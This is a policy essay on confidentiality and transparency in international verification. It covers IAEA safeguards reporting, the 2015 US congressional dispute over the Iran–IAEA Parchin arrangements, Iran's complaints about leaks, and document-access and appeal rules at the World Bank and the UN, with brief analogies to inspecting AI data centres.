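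An earlier safeguards model, from the 1960s, let the IAEA's Board publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without asking the states concerned. Under the newer model, a state can veto the publication of even a summary of its nuclear material.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as it keeps the documents available for further inspection. American companies can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, for similar treatment. Under the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company has to identify the document and give its reasons in full. The commission weighs protecting the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It doesn't assume that a document withheld from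 the public is also too sensitive to send to inspectors.

The additional protocol also gives states a way to limit what inspectors see in the places it opens to them. Inspections under *managed access* are arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Under Article 7, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. But the arrangements must not stop the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

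Inspectors checking whether a workshop has handled undeclared uranium can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory look for uranium particles, even if the owner has covered his machine tools and switched off the computer screens. If they need to identify the machines, however, the owner must remove the covers or the state must help them answer the question another way. The protocol generally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting. A day is enough time to cover a machine and perhaps to remove one, but uranium dust is hard to clean up completely.

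Managed access works well in the workshop because the dust reveals nothing about the machines. In an AI data centre's records, it would be much harder to separate what inspectors need from what must stay secret.

Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to protect confidential information strictly. The Board approves and periodically reviews the detailed rules, which must cover how staff handle the information, their conditions of employment, and the procedure after a breach or alleged breach. The protocol sets no penalties. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks, but its officials have immunity in national courts for their official acts unless the agency waives it. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and provides for a commission to settle disputes between a member state and the OPCW about breaches. Neither paragraph 5 nor Article 15 sets a penalty for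 a government that passes a Board document to a journalist.

### From a measurement to a sentence

Suppose an inspector at a fuel factory weighs the uranium and finds two kilograms less than the operator's records show. Small differences are normal, because no measurement is exact. She checks the records, takes samples for a laboratory and asks the operator to explain. The agency later tells the state where the factory is located its conclusions, so this state learns more about the inspection than any other government.

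Inspection results go to a team that evaluates the country as a whole. The team compares them with the state's declarations, satellite images and sometimes intelligence from other governments. Worldwide, the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency normally keeps its evaluation of each country internal.

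Once a year the Director General sends the Board a restricted *Safeguards Implementation Report*, which contains the agency's conclusions, the main problems it met and the cost of inspections in each state. A two-kilogram discrepancy that turned out to be a weighing error will probably not appear in the report. The Board discusses the report in a closed meeting, then allows the agency to publish a much shorter *Safeguards Statement* with some background. An inspector's work in one country contributes to a single sentence in that statement about dozens of countries.

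The latest statement is for 2025. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reported its figures. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, in 190 states:

| States in 2025 | Number | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
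| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Little or no nuclear material, with the old form of agreement | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None about material it had declared at several facilities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
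| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

Another three NPT members had no such agreement in force, so the agency drew no conclusion about them.

Readers can't tell from the statement whether one of the 63 countries is waiting because its evaluation is slow or because inspectors have found something odd. Governments sometimes explain a little more in their published speeches. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) told the Board that the agency could not draw its stronger conclusion about Ukraine because it could not verify some of the declared material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. It added that the agency had found nothing to suggest a proliferation problem.

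### Why contested cases become public

The public learns much more about a country under suspicion. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had last done so 20 years earlier, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days before the vote, the agency had reported that it could not verify the material at certain sites because Iran would not give it access. The Board would find it hard to keep such a report secret while asking other governments to act on it, and it has often lifted the restriction on reports about Iran after meeting to discuss them.

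Publishing the IAEA's reports on Iran is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of paragraph 5, since the reports are far more detailed than a summary and the Board doesn't wait for Iran's consent. IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency, reported that a spokesman for the country's atomic energy organisation cited Article VII.F and complained that the IAEA's reports were too detailed. His complaint has some force against publication, but less against what the IAEA tells the Board, because both Article VII.F and paragraph 5 allow it to report there. People can still disagree about how much detail the Board needs.

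Many of these reports reach the press before the Board meets. The agency sends them to many governments at once, and any of those governments can show a copy to a journalist with little risk of being identified. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* describes a confidential report seen by the German news agency dpa. In it, Grossi proposed a gradual rapprochement and technical talks about future inspections, while Iran had answered that talks about resuming inspections were impossible in the present security situation. Leaks like this one inform the public, but they also force Grossi to negotiate with Iran under press scrutiny.

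Leaks are selective because governments usually leak reports to help their own case. As a result, outsiders know a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme but little about the programmes of countries without determined enemies. Legislators can get less information than journalists do. In 2015, members of the US Congress asked for the IAEA's confidential arrangements with Iran but did not get them.

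### How the agency forms its judgement of a state

By 2012 many governments were complaining that they did not understand how the agency reached its judgements about them. Inspectors had once followed much the same criteria for every facility of a given type, so similar reactors in different countries got similar inspections. The agency had since begun to look at each country as a whole. Under this *state-level concept*, analysts work out how a particular country could get material for a weapon, and inspectors concentrate on the most plausible routes. A country that can't extract plutonium from used reactor fuel may therefore need fewer visits to its reactors than one that can.

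This makes better use of a limited budget, but it is harder for a state to predict or check. Critics, most persistently Russia, feared that the agency would judge countries by their politics or by intelligence from their rivals. The General Conference asked for an explanation that September. The agency's secretariat wrote a paper in 2013 that left many questions open, then a supplement in 2014 after further meetings with member states.

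The supplement listed six factors the agency would consider, including a country's nuclear facilities, its type of safeguards agreement and how well it cooperates. Officials also gave an assurance that the concept created no new legal rights for inspectors or duties for states. The IAEA (2025) reported to the General Conference that members had welcomed the supplement's clarifications and that the secretariat would keep the Board informed. In June 2026 the European Union, which supports the concept, was still looking forward to more information.

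The critics' objection was reasonable, even if some of them would have preferred weaker inspections. A government can now object if the agency uses a factor that isn't on the list. But judging a country's cooperation is partly a matter of opinion, and each country's analysis is confidential, so a country that feels unfairly treated can't compare its analysis with its neighbour's. If the agency published the analyses, a country that was cheating could see which route to a bomb the inspectors considered least likely. An AI inspectorate that chose which data centres to inspect by risk would face the same objection, and could partly answer it by publishing its factors before its first inspection.

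### What the Board used to learn

The agency also became less open with its own Board about how well inspections were going. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) compares the Safeguards Implementation Reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. In its report for 2000, the agency said how often it had met two goals. The quantity goal was to check enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a *significant quantity* of material, roughly enough for a first bomb, over a set period, usually a year. The timeliness goal was to check often enough to rule out an abrupt diversion. The agency had fully met the quantity goal at 86 per cent of 182 power reactors, but at only six of nine enrichment plants. It also analysed the reasons for each failure without naming the plant or the country.

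By 2010 the report no longer separated the two goals or gave results for material that can go into a weapon without further enrichment. The report for 2015 contained no results. According to FDD's tables, inspectors spent 433 person-days in 2010 at enrichment plants in countries without an additional protocol, and met their objectives at six of the eight plants that the agency evaluated. In 2015 they spent 1,707 person-days at eleven such plants, but the Board could no longer see at how many they had met their objectives.

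FDD accepts that the agency's move away from uniform criteria explains part of this. But the agency's guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, so FDD thinks the agency should report whether it meets them. Such reporting would mainly help the Board, because the full report is restricted. FDD nevertheless printed some of the tables in a public paper, and it is hard to see what harm these old totals could do.

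*IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) recommends a different kind of openness, with short public briefs on important issues, training for new diplomats in the history of safeguards, and more consultation with states that question the agency's authority. Laura Rockwood, who wrote it with three colleagues at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, was a senior lawyer at the agency and one of the main drafters of the additional protocol. She and her colleagues think many of these steps could be taken soon. Better explanations could correct misunderstandings about the agency's powers, but they would not help anyone check its conclusions. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, has also argued for more openness.

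There are good reasons for caution about publishing inspection results. As FDD itself points out, a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. The cause may be a failed camera, but a newspaper could easily report that the agency had lost track of a country's uranium. Leaving out names gives little protection when there are only a few plants of one kind. In 2000 the agency had four reprocessing plants under safeguards and fully met its quantity goal at three, so a well-informed reader might guess which one was the exception. A state that wanted to cheat could also use the results to learn where inspections most often fall short. States choose whether to accept an additional protocol, so one that fears embarrassment can refuse.

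Most of these dangers are smaller when results are old or combined across many facilities. The agency could publish how often it met its goals at power reactors after a delay of two or three years, and give the figures for reprocessing and enrichment plants only to the Board. Outsiders could then see whether its work was getting better or worse, but they still could not check its conclusion about any one country.

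### Who can judge the inspectors?

The inspected state knows the most about its own case. It learns the results, and under the additional protocol its officials may accompany the inspectors. It can also object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose another, although the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board. This gives the state power over the agency, which a state with something to hide may use to get a weaker inspection.

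The Board comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, but it mostly judges the agency's conclusions without seeing the evaluations behind them. A few governments can compare those conclusions with what their own satellites and intelligence services have found. A smaller country on the Board has to trust either the agency or a more powerful member.

The agency has a group of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, but the Director General appoints them and they advise him. If they also reported to the Board, the smaller countries on it would have a source of advice that didn't depend on a powerful ally. Rockwood and her colleagues considered changing the group's role, but thought this would be harder to achieve than their other proposals for strengthening the agency's authority.

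The public sees the least of the agency's inspections. It can read the rules and the yearly conclusions, but it can rarely judge the work behind them unless a dispute brings a report into the open. Even the agency's transparency policy, which dates from 1996, was still secret 19 years later, according to McIntosh and Burr in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. They also note that researchers can read some documents in American and British archives that the agency keeps closed in Vienna.

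## What happened when the US Congress asked for the IAEA's confidential arrangements with Iran?

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under this Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran would cut its stock of enriched uranium from 9,900 kilograms to 300 and remove two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other countries would lift the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear programme. The text of the deal was public, but members of Congress, who had two months to review it, soon learned they could not read two documents about how inspectors would investigate Iran's past nuclear activities.

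### The Roadmap and the Review Act

Those documents belonged to a separate agreement between Iran and the IAEA, called the Roadmap. The agency had evidence that Iran had once worked on nuclear weapons, and the Roadmap gave the two sides until 15 October to resolve the remaining questions. Its published text (IAEA, 2015) mentions one "separate arrangement" on those questions and another on Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, was to give the Board his final assessment by 15 December.

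Most of the dispute was about Parchin. The agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear detonators there, and satellite images suggested that someone had since tried to clean up the site, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*. Iran denied any work on nuclear weapons and had for years refused to let inspectors in.

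The arrangements also affected when Iran would get sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix C* explains that Iran had to supply all the information the agency required before the deal could take effect and the relief could begin. Nobody could judge how much Iran had to do to get that relief without knowing what the agency had agreed to accept.

In May 2015 Congress had tried to make sure that it would see everything by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required the president to send it any nuclear agreement with Iran before he lifted sanctions. The Congressional Record's *Finding That the President Has Not Complied With Section 2* (2015), a transcript of a later House debate, reproduces the act's definition of "agreement". It covers an agreement that "includes the United States", together with related materials such as annexes, side agreements and "technical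 or other understandings", whether or not they are legally binding. The Obama administration sent Congress the deal on 19 July without the two arrangements.

Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, had asked about Parchin a few days earlier at a meeting with agency officials in Vienna. The officials told them that a side agreement covered the details, and that the agency would not share it with other nations, Congress or the public. A press release of 14 July had already mentioned the arrangements, although the Jewish Chronicle reported that the two men had uncovered them by chance. Wichita Liberty (2015), a Kansas blog, noted that a spokesperson for Pompeo acknowledged the earlier mention. Because the arrangements' existence was public but their contents were not, they were shallow secrets in Pozen's terms.

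It was hard to find out what the administration knew about the arrangements. A Republican congressman said Secretary of State John Kerry had testified that he had not seen them. Senator Tom Cotton's office, which was not a neutral source, collected further statements. Kerry had said that members of his negotiating team might have read the texts, and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had said that some of his staff might have had access. Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator, then confirmed in an interview that she had seen them.

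The administration said it had no copies to hand over, but Sherman's answer weakened the claim that the texts had to stay between the agency and Iran. According to another statement from Senator Tom Cotton's office, Republican leaders in both chambers joined Cotton and Pompeo in arguing that the administration had a duty to obtain the documents and submit them.

### A closed meeting, then a leak

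On 5 August Amano met the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in private. Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, said he had explained his legal duty to protect safeguards information. He warned reporters that if he broke a promise of confidentiality to one country, "no country will share information with us". Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, also quoted him as saying that the United States had a confidential arrangement of its own. HuffPost reported that Sherman made the same point at a hearing that day and offered to brief senators in private on what she knew.

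The senators could question Amano at the meeting, but they had nothing to compare his answers with. Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman and the Review Act's main sponsor, said the meeting had left him "far less assured", according to RFE/RL's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators*. The Hill's *Senators fume over secret Iran info* described several senators as frustrated by what they saw as needless stonewalling.

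Two weeks later a journalist got what the senators had not. On 19 August the Associated Press reported on a draft of the Parchin arrangement, and it published the text the next day. The draft had six short paragraphs:

1. Iran would give the agency photographs of places that both sides had agreed on, "taking into account military concerns".
2. It would provide videos of the places on the same terms.
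3. It would also provide seven samples from inside one building and others from two points outside the complex, so that a laboratory could look for traces of nuclear material.
4. The agency would make sure that all this was authentic. Iran would use its own equipment, built to the agency's specifications, with the agency's containers and seals.
5. Afterwards, "as a courtesy by Iran", the Director General would visit Parchin as a guest of the government, together with his deputy for safeguards.
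6. The two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

Critics concluded that Iran would inspect itself. Ted Poe, a Republican congressman and former judge, compared this to letting a burglar have twelve burglars on his jury. His comparison leaves out the draft's fourth paragraph, which gave the agency some control over the samples. But the draft doesn't specify whether inspectors would stand next to the Iranians taking the samples, watch them on camera or only check the seals afterwards. Seals alone would not show whether a sample came from the right place.

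Readers also had to trust that the leaked text was accurate. The Associated Press could transcribe the draft but not keep it, and relied on two anonymous officials who said that it did not differ from the final version. The published transcript begins by calling the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic of Iran. That may be only a copying mistake, but outsiders had no original to check it against.

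In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) called the arrangements "technically sound" and said he was disturbed by suggestions that the agency had handed its inspections over to Iran. He added that he had the same duty of confidentiality to other countries for hundreds of such arrangements. He did not claim that the published text was false. The secrecy made it harder for the agency to defend itself, because he could reject the critics' reading of the text but could not quote the terms that might have proved them wrong.

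### The House votes

On 10 September the House of Representatives debated House Resolution 411, which Pompeo had introduced. It declared that the president had not complied with the Review Act because he had not sent the two side agreements, and that the review period had therefore not begun. The House adopted it by 245 votes to 186, along party lines. Even Nita Lowey, a Democrat who opposed the nuclear deal and complained that the process for Parchin lacked transparency, voted no and called the measures before the House that week partisan.

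The resolution had no practical effect, because one chamber can't bind the president by itself. Democrats in the Senate blocked a vote on rejecting the deal, the review period ran out a week later, and the deal took effect in January 2016.

No court settled who was right about the law, either. The act's definition names side agreements and is about as broad as its drafters could make it, so the Republicans had a good case that it covered the arrangements. But the United States was not a party to either arrangement, and the act didn't explain how a president could send Congress documents he did not have and that belonged to an international agency.

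### What each side argued

Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the Republicans' main argument, which did not depend on the wording of the act. He said that sound verification had to be the basis of any deal, and that members could not fully assess this one without reading how the agency would verify it. He also said that without a clear account of Iran's past experiments, the United States would struggle to estimate how quickly Iran could build a weapon, and that Iran would treat the terms for Parchin as a precedent the next time inspectors wanted to visit a military base.

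Adam Schiff, who led the Democrats' side of the debate, replied that Royce was confusing different kinds of inspection. The deal had separate rules for known nuclear sites, which would be monitored continuously, and for sites that might later arouse suspicion. The Parchin arrangement concerned past work, about which American intelligence already knew a great deal. If Schiff was right, Congress could judge most of the deal without the two documents. But ordinary citizens could not check his claim because they had not seen the intelligence he relied on.

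Amano's argument concerned the agency's other members. Every state with a safeguards agreement has told inspectors things it would not tell its neighbours, and some of those states are on bad terms with Washington. If the agency disclosed one state's file because a powerful legislature demanded it, the others would expect it to disclose theirs too. If it made an exception for Congress, Iran's parliament could also ask for the agency's arrangements with the United States, and the agency would have no principled reason to refuse.

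This is a strong reason to protect what a state tells the inspectors, but a weaker one to hide what the inspectors have agreed to do, which is more like a rule than a fact about the state. The leaked draft contains no coordinates, weapon descriptions or commercial secrets. The photographs and videos might have revealed something about a military base, but the terms on which Iran handed them over would not. The draft does reveal how much the agency had conceded. Iran may have wanted to hide that from its rivals, and the agency may have wanted to hide it from other states that would ask for the same terms.

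The leak also did not do the harm that Amano feared, at least at Parchin, where Iran went ahead with the sampling a few weeks later. This is only modest evidence that he was wrong. Iran badly wanted the sanctions lifted, and a state with less to gain might have stopped cooperating. Other governments could also tell an anonymous leak from a decision by the agency to publish.

### What happened at Parchin

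In September 2015 Iranian technicians took the samples with no inspectors present. Amano told the Board that the Iranians had wiped the surfaces, but that the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. He and his deputy then visited the building, which the agency had previously seen only in satellite images. They found no equipment but noticed signs of recent renovation.

The critics were right that Iran would take the samples itself, though the agency did monitor the process, as it had said it would. It is harder to say whether that monitoring was good enough, because the agency did not publish the full procedure.

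The agency gave the Board its final assessment that December, and the assessment later became public. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and that some work had continued after that, so it was not the whitewash that some critics had predicted. The agency also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and it had no credible signs of the work after 2009.

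The laboratory found two particles of uranium in the Parchin samples that appeared to be man-made, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran claimed that it had used the building to store chemicals. The agency replied that the evidence did not support this, and that Iran's construction at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Better sampling could not have fully made up for those years of construction. On 15 December the Board closed the investigation, which removed an obstacle to sanctions relief even though Iran had not answered every question convincingly. A legislator who had read the arrangements in August might have foreseen this, because the Roadmap required an assessment by a fixed date but did not require Iran's answers to be satisfactory.

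Royce's fear about precedent has not clearly come true. In 2020, after the Board's resolution on access, Iran let the agency's own inspectors take samples at the two places they had asked to see. But neither was a working military base like Parchin, so the harder case of inspectors taking samples at such a base remained untested.

Another leaked document arguably mattered more. In July 2016 the Associated Press published details of a confidential plan that Iran had given the IAEA for the later years of the deal. From January 2027 Iran would start replacing its 5,060 old centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced ones, which together could enrich uranium more than twice as fast. The AP calculated that the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb could then fall from a year to six months or less. President Obama had already said that this time would shrink almost to zero after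 13 to 15 years, so the broad outline was already public. But the public text of the deal gave few details about the years after the first ten, and people would have wanted those details when deciding whether the deal merely postponed the problem.

### Iran says the agency can't keep a secret

In 2015 American legislators complained that the IAEA was too secretive, while Iran now complains that the agency isn't secretive enough. Iran has much more at stake than the legislators did, because the United States and Israel have bombed its nuclear sites.

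In June 2025, shortly before the first attacks, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, which they said showed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. No independent source has publicly confirmed this. After the attacks Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which the president signed on 2 July. Grossi, who now leads the agency, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to a Persian version of an agency report of November 2026 that the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

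Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed a new agreement in Cairo that September. It set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, including the damaged ones. The report's short account of the agreement mentions no new protection for confidential information, though the law had made such protection politically important. The Iranian government declared the agreement void barely ten weeks later, on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran.

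That resolution helps to explain Iran's position. The Board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's enriched uranium, including its location, quantity and form. Grossi sends these reports to the Board and the UN Security Council, and the United States sits on both. The United States, which has bombed Iran, can therefore get information about Iran's uranium without anyone leaking it or breaking the confidentiality rules. Their drafters do not seem to have planned for a Board member at war with the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is not met in such a case, because the monitoring may help the other side to attack.

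The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March Grossi said in Washington that Iran had a new underground enrichment facility at Isfahan, which inspectors had not yet visited. Iran's mission in Vienna called his remarks "deeply troubling", according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal* reported that Iran considered them a breach of its safeguards agreement and the agency's Statute. The complaint is not absurd, because Iran had announced a new enrichment site in 2025 without publicly saying where it was. But Grossi also had a reason to tell governments and the public about a facility his inspectors had not checked.

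Other accusations are vaguer. In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi had "become one of our enemies" and was passing information to them. The remarks quoted in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) include no evidence, and the agency did not immediately respond. Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) reports that nine days later a foreign ministry spokesman blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks of the agency's reports to Western media. Prensa Latina and Sputnik belong to the Cuban and Russian states, which are friendly to Iran. The agency's reports do leak, but not only to Western media. The Iranian news site Tabnak described its text of the November report as an exclusive.

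Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, made a more careful case to the Board that month. He questioned whether information from inspections could help someone plan new attacks, and pointed to American threats and reported rewards for information about Iran's nuclear sites and staff. Iran would therefore judge each inspection request separately, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet sympathetic to Iran. Najafi also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not used that right. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 law.

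Grossi has offered to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security, and told the Security Council in October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help. But he has not accepted that those concerns excuse Iran from inspections. The agency inspected the Bushehr power plant in autumn 2026 but could not visit the other facilities it asked to see. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the level needed for a bomb, and the agency can no longer say what has happened to it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

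Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, but it also gives Iran a convenient excuse for keeping inspectors out. As with Iraq in the late 1990s, outsiders can't tell whether the government is hiding something or only protecting itself.

### What could have satisfied both sides in 2015?

Only a few members of Congress needed to read the arrangements, and they could have done so without keeping a copy. In the same year, the administration let members read the draft of a Pacific trade agreement in a guarded room in the Capitol, as long as they left their notes behind. Similarly, an IAEA official could have brought the two documents to Washington, shown them to the party leaders and the senior members of the foreign affairs and intelligence committees from both parties, answered questions, and taken the documents away again. The official's explanations would have been especially useful for the fourth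 paragraph of the Parchin draft, which even a careful reader couldn't have understood without help.

A reading room would have left the public out. Iran and the agency could have agreed to publish a one-page summary stating who would take the samples, how inspectors would watch them do it, and whether the terms applied to any other site. The legislators who had read the originals could then have said whether the summary was fair, so the public would not have had to rely only on the word of the people whose work was in question. Iran and the agency could also have agreed to publish the full text once the Board had closed the investigation. The governments in the deal later did something similar with several decisions of their joint commission, which they kept confidential at first and published in December 2016.

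Even if Congress had seen the arrangements, some Republicans would still have opposed the deal, and a member could have leaked the contents. But the risk of a leak looks small compared with what happened. The draft leaked anyway, and the IAEA had to defend it without being able to discuss it.

The agency had promised Iran confidentiality, so it could not have offered any of this without Iran's consent. The time to ask was before Iran signed the Roadmap, when it still needed Congress not to block the deal. The American negotiators knew by then that the Review Act covered side agreements, because the president had signed it in May. Governments that negotiate inspections of AI data centres will likewise find it much easier to settle which legislators may read the terms if they do so before signing.

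## Can the public obtain documents from international organisations?

In 2015 members of Congress could at least question the American negotiators of the Iran deal and vote on it. Ordinary citizens have much less power over an international organisation. National freedom-of-information laws don't normally apply to it, and it usually has immunity from lawsuits in national courts. Anyone who wants to read its files therefore depends on its own rules for releasing them.

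A full set of rules starts with a presumption that the organisation will release any document unless a listed exception covers it. Suppose a researcher asks for a report about a broken security camera at a data centre, and there is an exception for security. Officials then apply a *harm test*, judging whether releasing this report would damage the interest the exception protects. If the company replaced the camera a year ago, releasing the report would probably do no harm, and the researcher should get it. If release would do harm, officials consider a *public-interest override*, which lets them release the report anyway if the public's need for it outweighs the harm. They have to reply by a deadline, and the researcher can appeal against a refusal, ideally to someone independent.

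### Ten exceptions at the World Bank

The World Bank, which lends money to governments for development, has one of the most detailed policies of this kind. Its rules that took effect in July 2010 promised to release any information it holds that falls outside ten exceptions (World Bank, 2010). The exceptions protect information including personal records, legal advice, people's safety, investigations, internal debate and material that governments or companies supplied in confidence. The World Bank's *Policy* still lists ten exceptions, but the one for communications of the executive directors, who represent member countries on the Bank's Board, now also covers those of the Bank's governors.

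Most of these exceptions have no real harm test. The Bank decided in advance that releasing certain kinds of document would do harm, so an official only has to decide which kind a document is. The safety exception is stricter, because it applies only if release is likely to endanger someone or the environment. The Inter-American Development Bank did the same in its *Access to Information Policy* (2011), withholding whole categories of document because it had already judged that the harm of release outweighed the benefit.

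The override is also narrow, since it can apply only to internal administration, deliberations and some financial information. A government that gives the Bank a document in confidence can block its release, however much the public needs it. The Bank's internal appeals committee confirmed this in a case described in *World Bank Appeals Board Issues First Decisions* (2013). The Global Transparency Initiative (2009), which campaigned for openness at international financial institutions, had objected to this veto when the policy was still a draft. It accepted that other parties have legitimate interests, but thought the Bank could protect those interests without a veto. Borrowers also have some influence over documents the Bank writes itself. Before staff finish a report on a country, they ask its government to point out anything confidential or likely to damage relations, and may then change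 the text.

The Bank also has its own veto. In exceptional circumstances it may withhold information it would normally release if it thinks the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefits. For most documents the director concerned can make this decision, so officials can keep documents about their own country programmes from the public. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2018) criticised a similar power in a draft policy of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

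The World Bank tries to answer requests within 20 working days, but may take longer over complex ones. It can also refuse requests it considers unreasonable, for instance when someone makes six or more in six months. The Centre for Law and Democracy and Bank Information Center's *Accessing Information from the World Bank* (2023) advises people who need to make more requests to have a second person submit some of them.

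The Bank releases transcripts of Board meetings after 10 years and most of its highly classified Board papers after 20, unless they contain material that stays closed permanently, such as legal advice or information that governments gave in confidence. A fixed date is useful because officials don't have to find a reason to release an old document.

### Who decides an appeal?

If the World Bank refuses a request, the requester has 60 days to appeal to an internal committee that reports to the Bank's management. If the committee upholds the refusal, the requester can sometimes appeal again to a board of outside experts, whom the Bank's president nominates. But according to the Bank's *Appeals*, these experts decide only whether the Bank broke its own policy. The internal committee has the final say on the override and on the Bank's power to withhold information that it would normally release.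 Nobody can appeal a decision of the executive directors.

One case shows how much difference the outside experts can make. In August 2020, someone asked the Bank for its audits and evaluations of the response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Bank sent 11 progress reports and said it had not carried out a full evaluation. After the requester appealed, staff found 16 more documents. Two were already public, and the committee withheld the other 14 as internal deliberations. Most of them were *aide-memoires*, in which Bank staff record what they found and agreed during a visit.

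The experts read all 14 documents and ordered the Bank to release ten (World Bank Access to Information Appeals Board, *Access to Information Appeals Board Decision Case Number AI7146-A*, 2021). The ten contained facts or decisions, so publishing them would not expose an unfinished debate. The Bank had called them "sensitive", but its policy has no exception for sensitive information. The other four contained opinions, or recommendations that still needed a decision. The experts had no power to make the Bank black out the protected passages and release the rest, so they let it withhold all four in full.

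That last point is a serious weakness, and the experts once took a firmer view of it. McIntosh (2014) reported in *Appeals Body Says World Bank Violated Access Policy* that they had criticised the Bank for withholding entire documents when it could easily have deleted the protected parts.

The World Bank published the ten Ebola documents, which appear in its *AIAB Decisions on Appeals*. But the experts' decision came almost 16 months after the request, far too late for anyone who wanted to influence the response to the outbreak.

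The Bank's overall figures look much better than this case suggests. According to its *Access to Information Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022*, the Bank closed 450 requests in the year to June 2022, 81 per cent of them within 20 working days. It met 322 in whole or in part and denied only seven. However, it counted the other 121 separately. It had found no records for 23 of these, and seven more concerned information that fell under an exception, so the number of refusals was arguably 14.

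Most requests are easy to meet. The World Bank's (2025) list for July 2025 includes one request for the data behind a published report and another for funding. If the Bank numbers its cases consecutively, comparing this list with one published two years earlier (World Bank, 2023) suggests that it gets about 670 requests a year.

Appeals better show how the Bank handles requests it would rather refuse. In the same year to June 2022, the internal committee dealt with nine appeals and overturned no refusals. In four of them, though, the Bank had published the information before the committee considered the case, so an appeal may work simply by making officials look again. The outside experts decided two appeals that year and partly overturned the Bank's decision in both.

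Few appeals reach the experts. The World Bank's *AIC Decisions on Appeals* lists 102 decisions by the internal committee between August 2010 and May 2026, while the experts' list has only 18, at least six of which led to the release of documents. In the latest on that list, *Access to Information Appeals Board decision Case Number AI8644* (2024), the experts took more than eight months to dismiss an appeal without considering its merits.

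### The United Nations and the inspectorates

The World Bank is more open than most international organisations. The UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General, has long had rules for classifying documents. A 2007 bulletin sets out what officials should treat as sensitive, including information that governments have supplied in confidence, and allows them to declassify much of it after 20 years. But it gives outsiders no procedure for requesting a document and no right of appeal. In a 2017 report to the General Assembly, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, criticised the UN for having no organisation-wide access policy. Some UN bodies, such as its development programme, had adopted their own.

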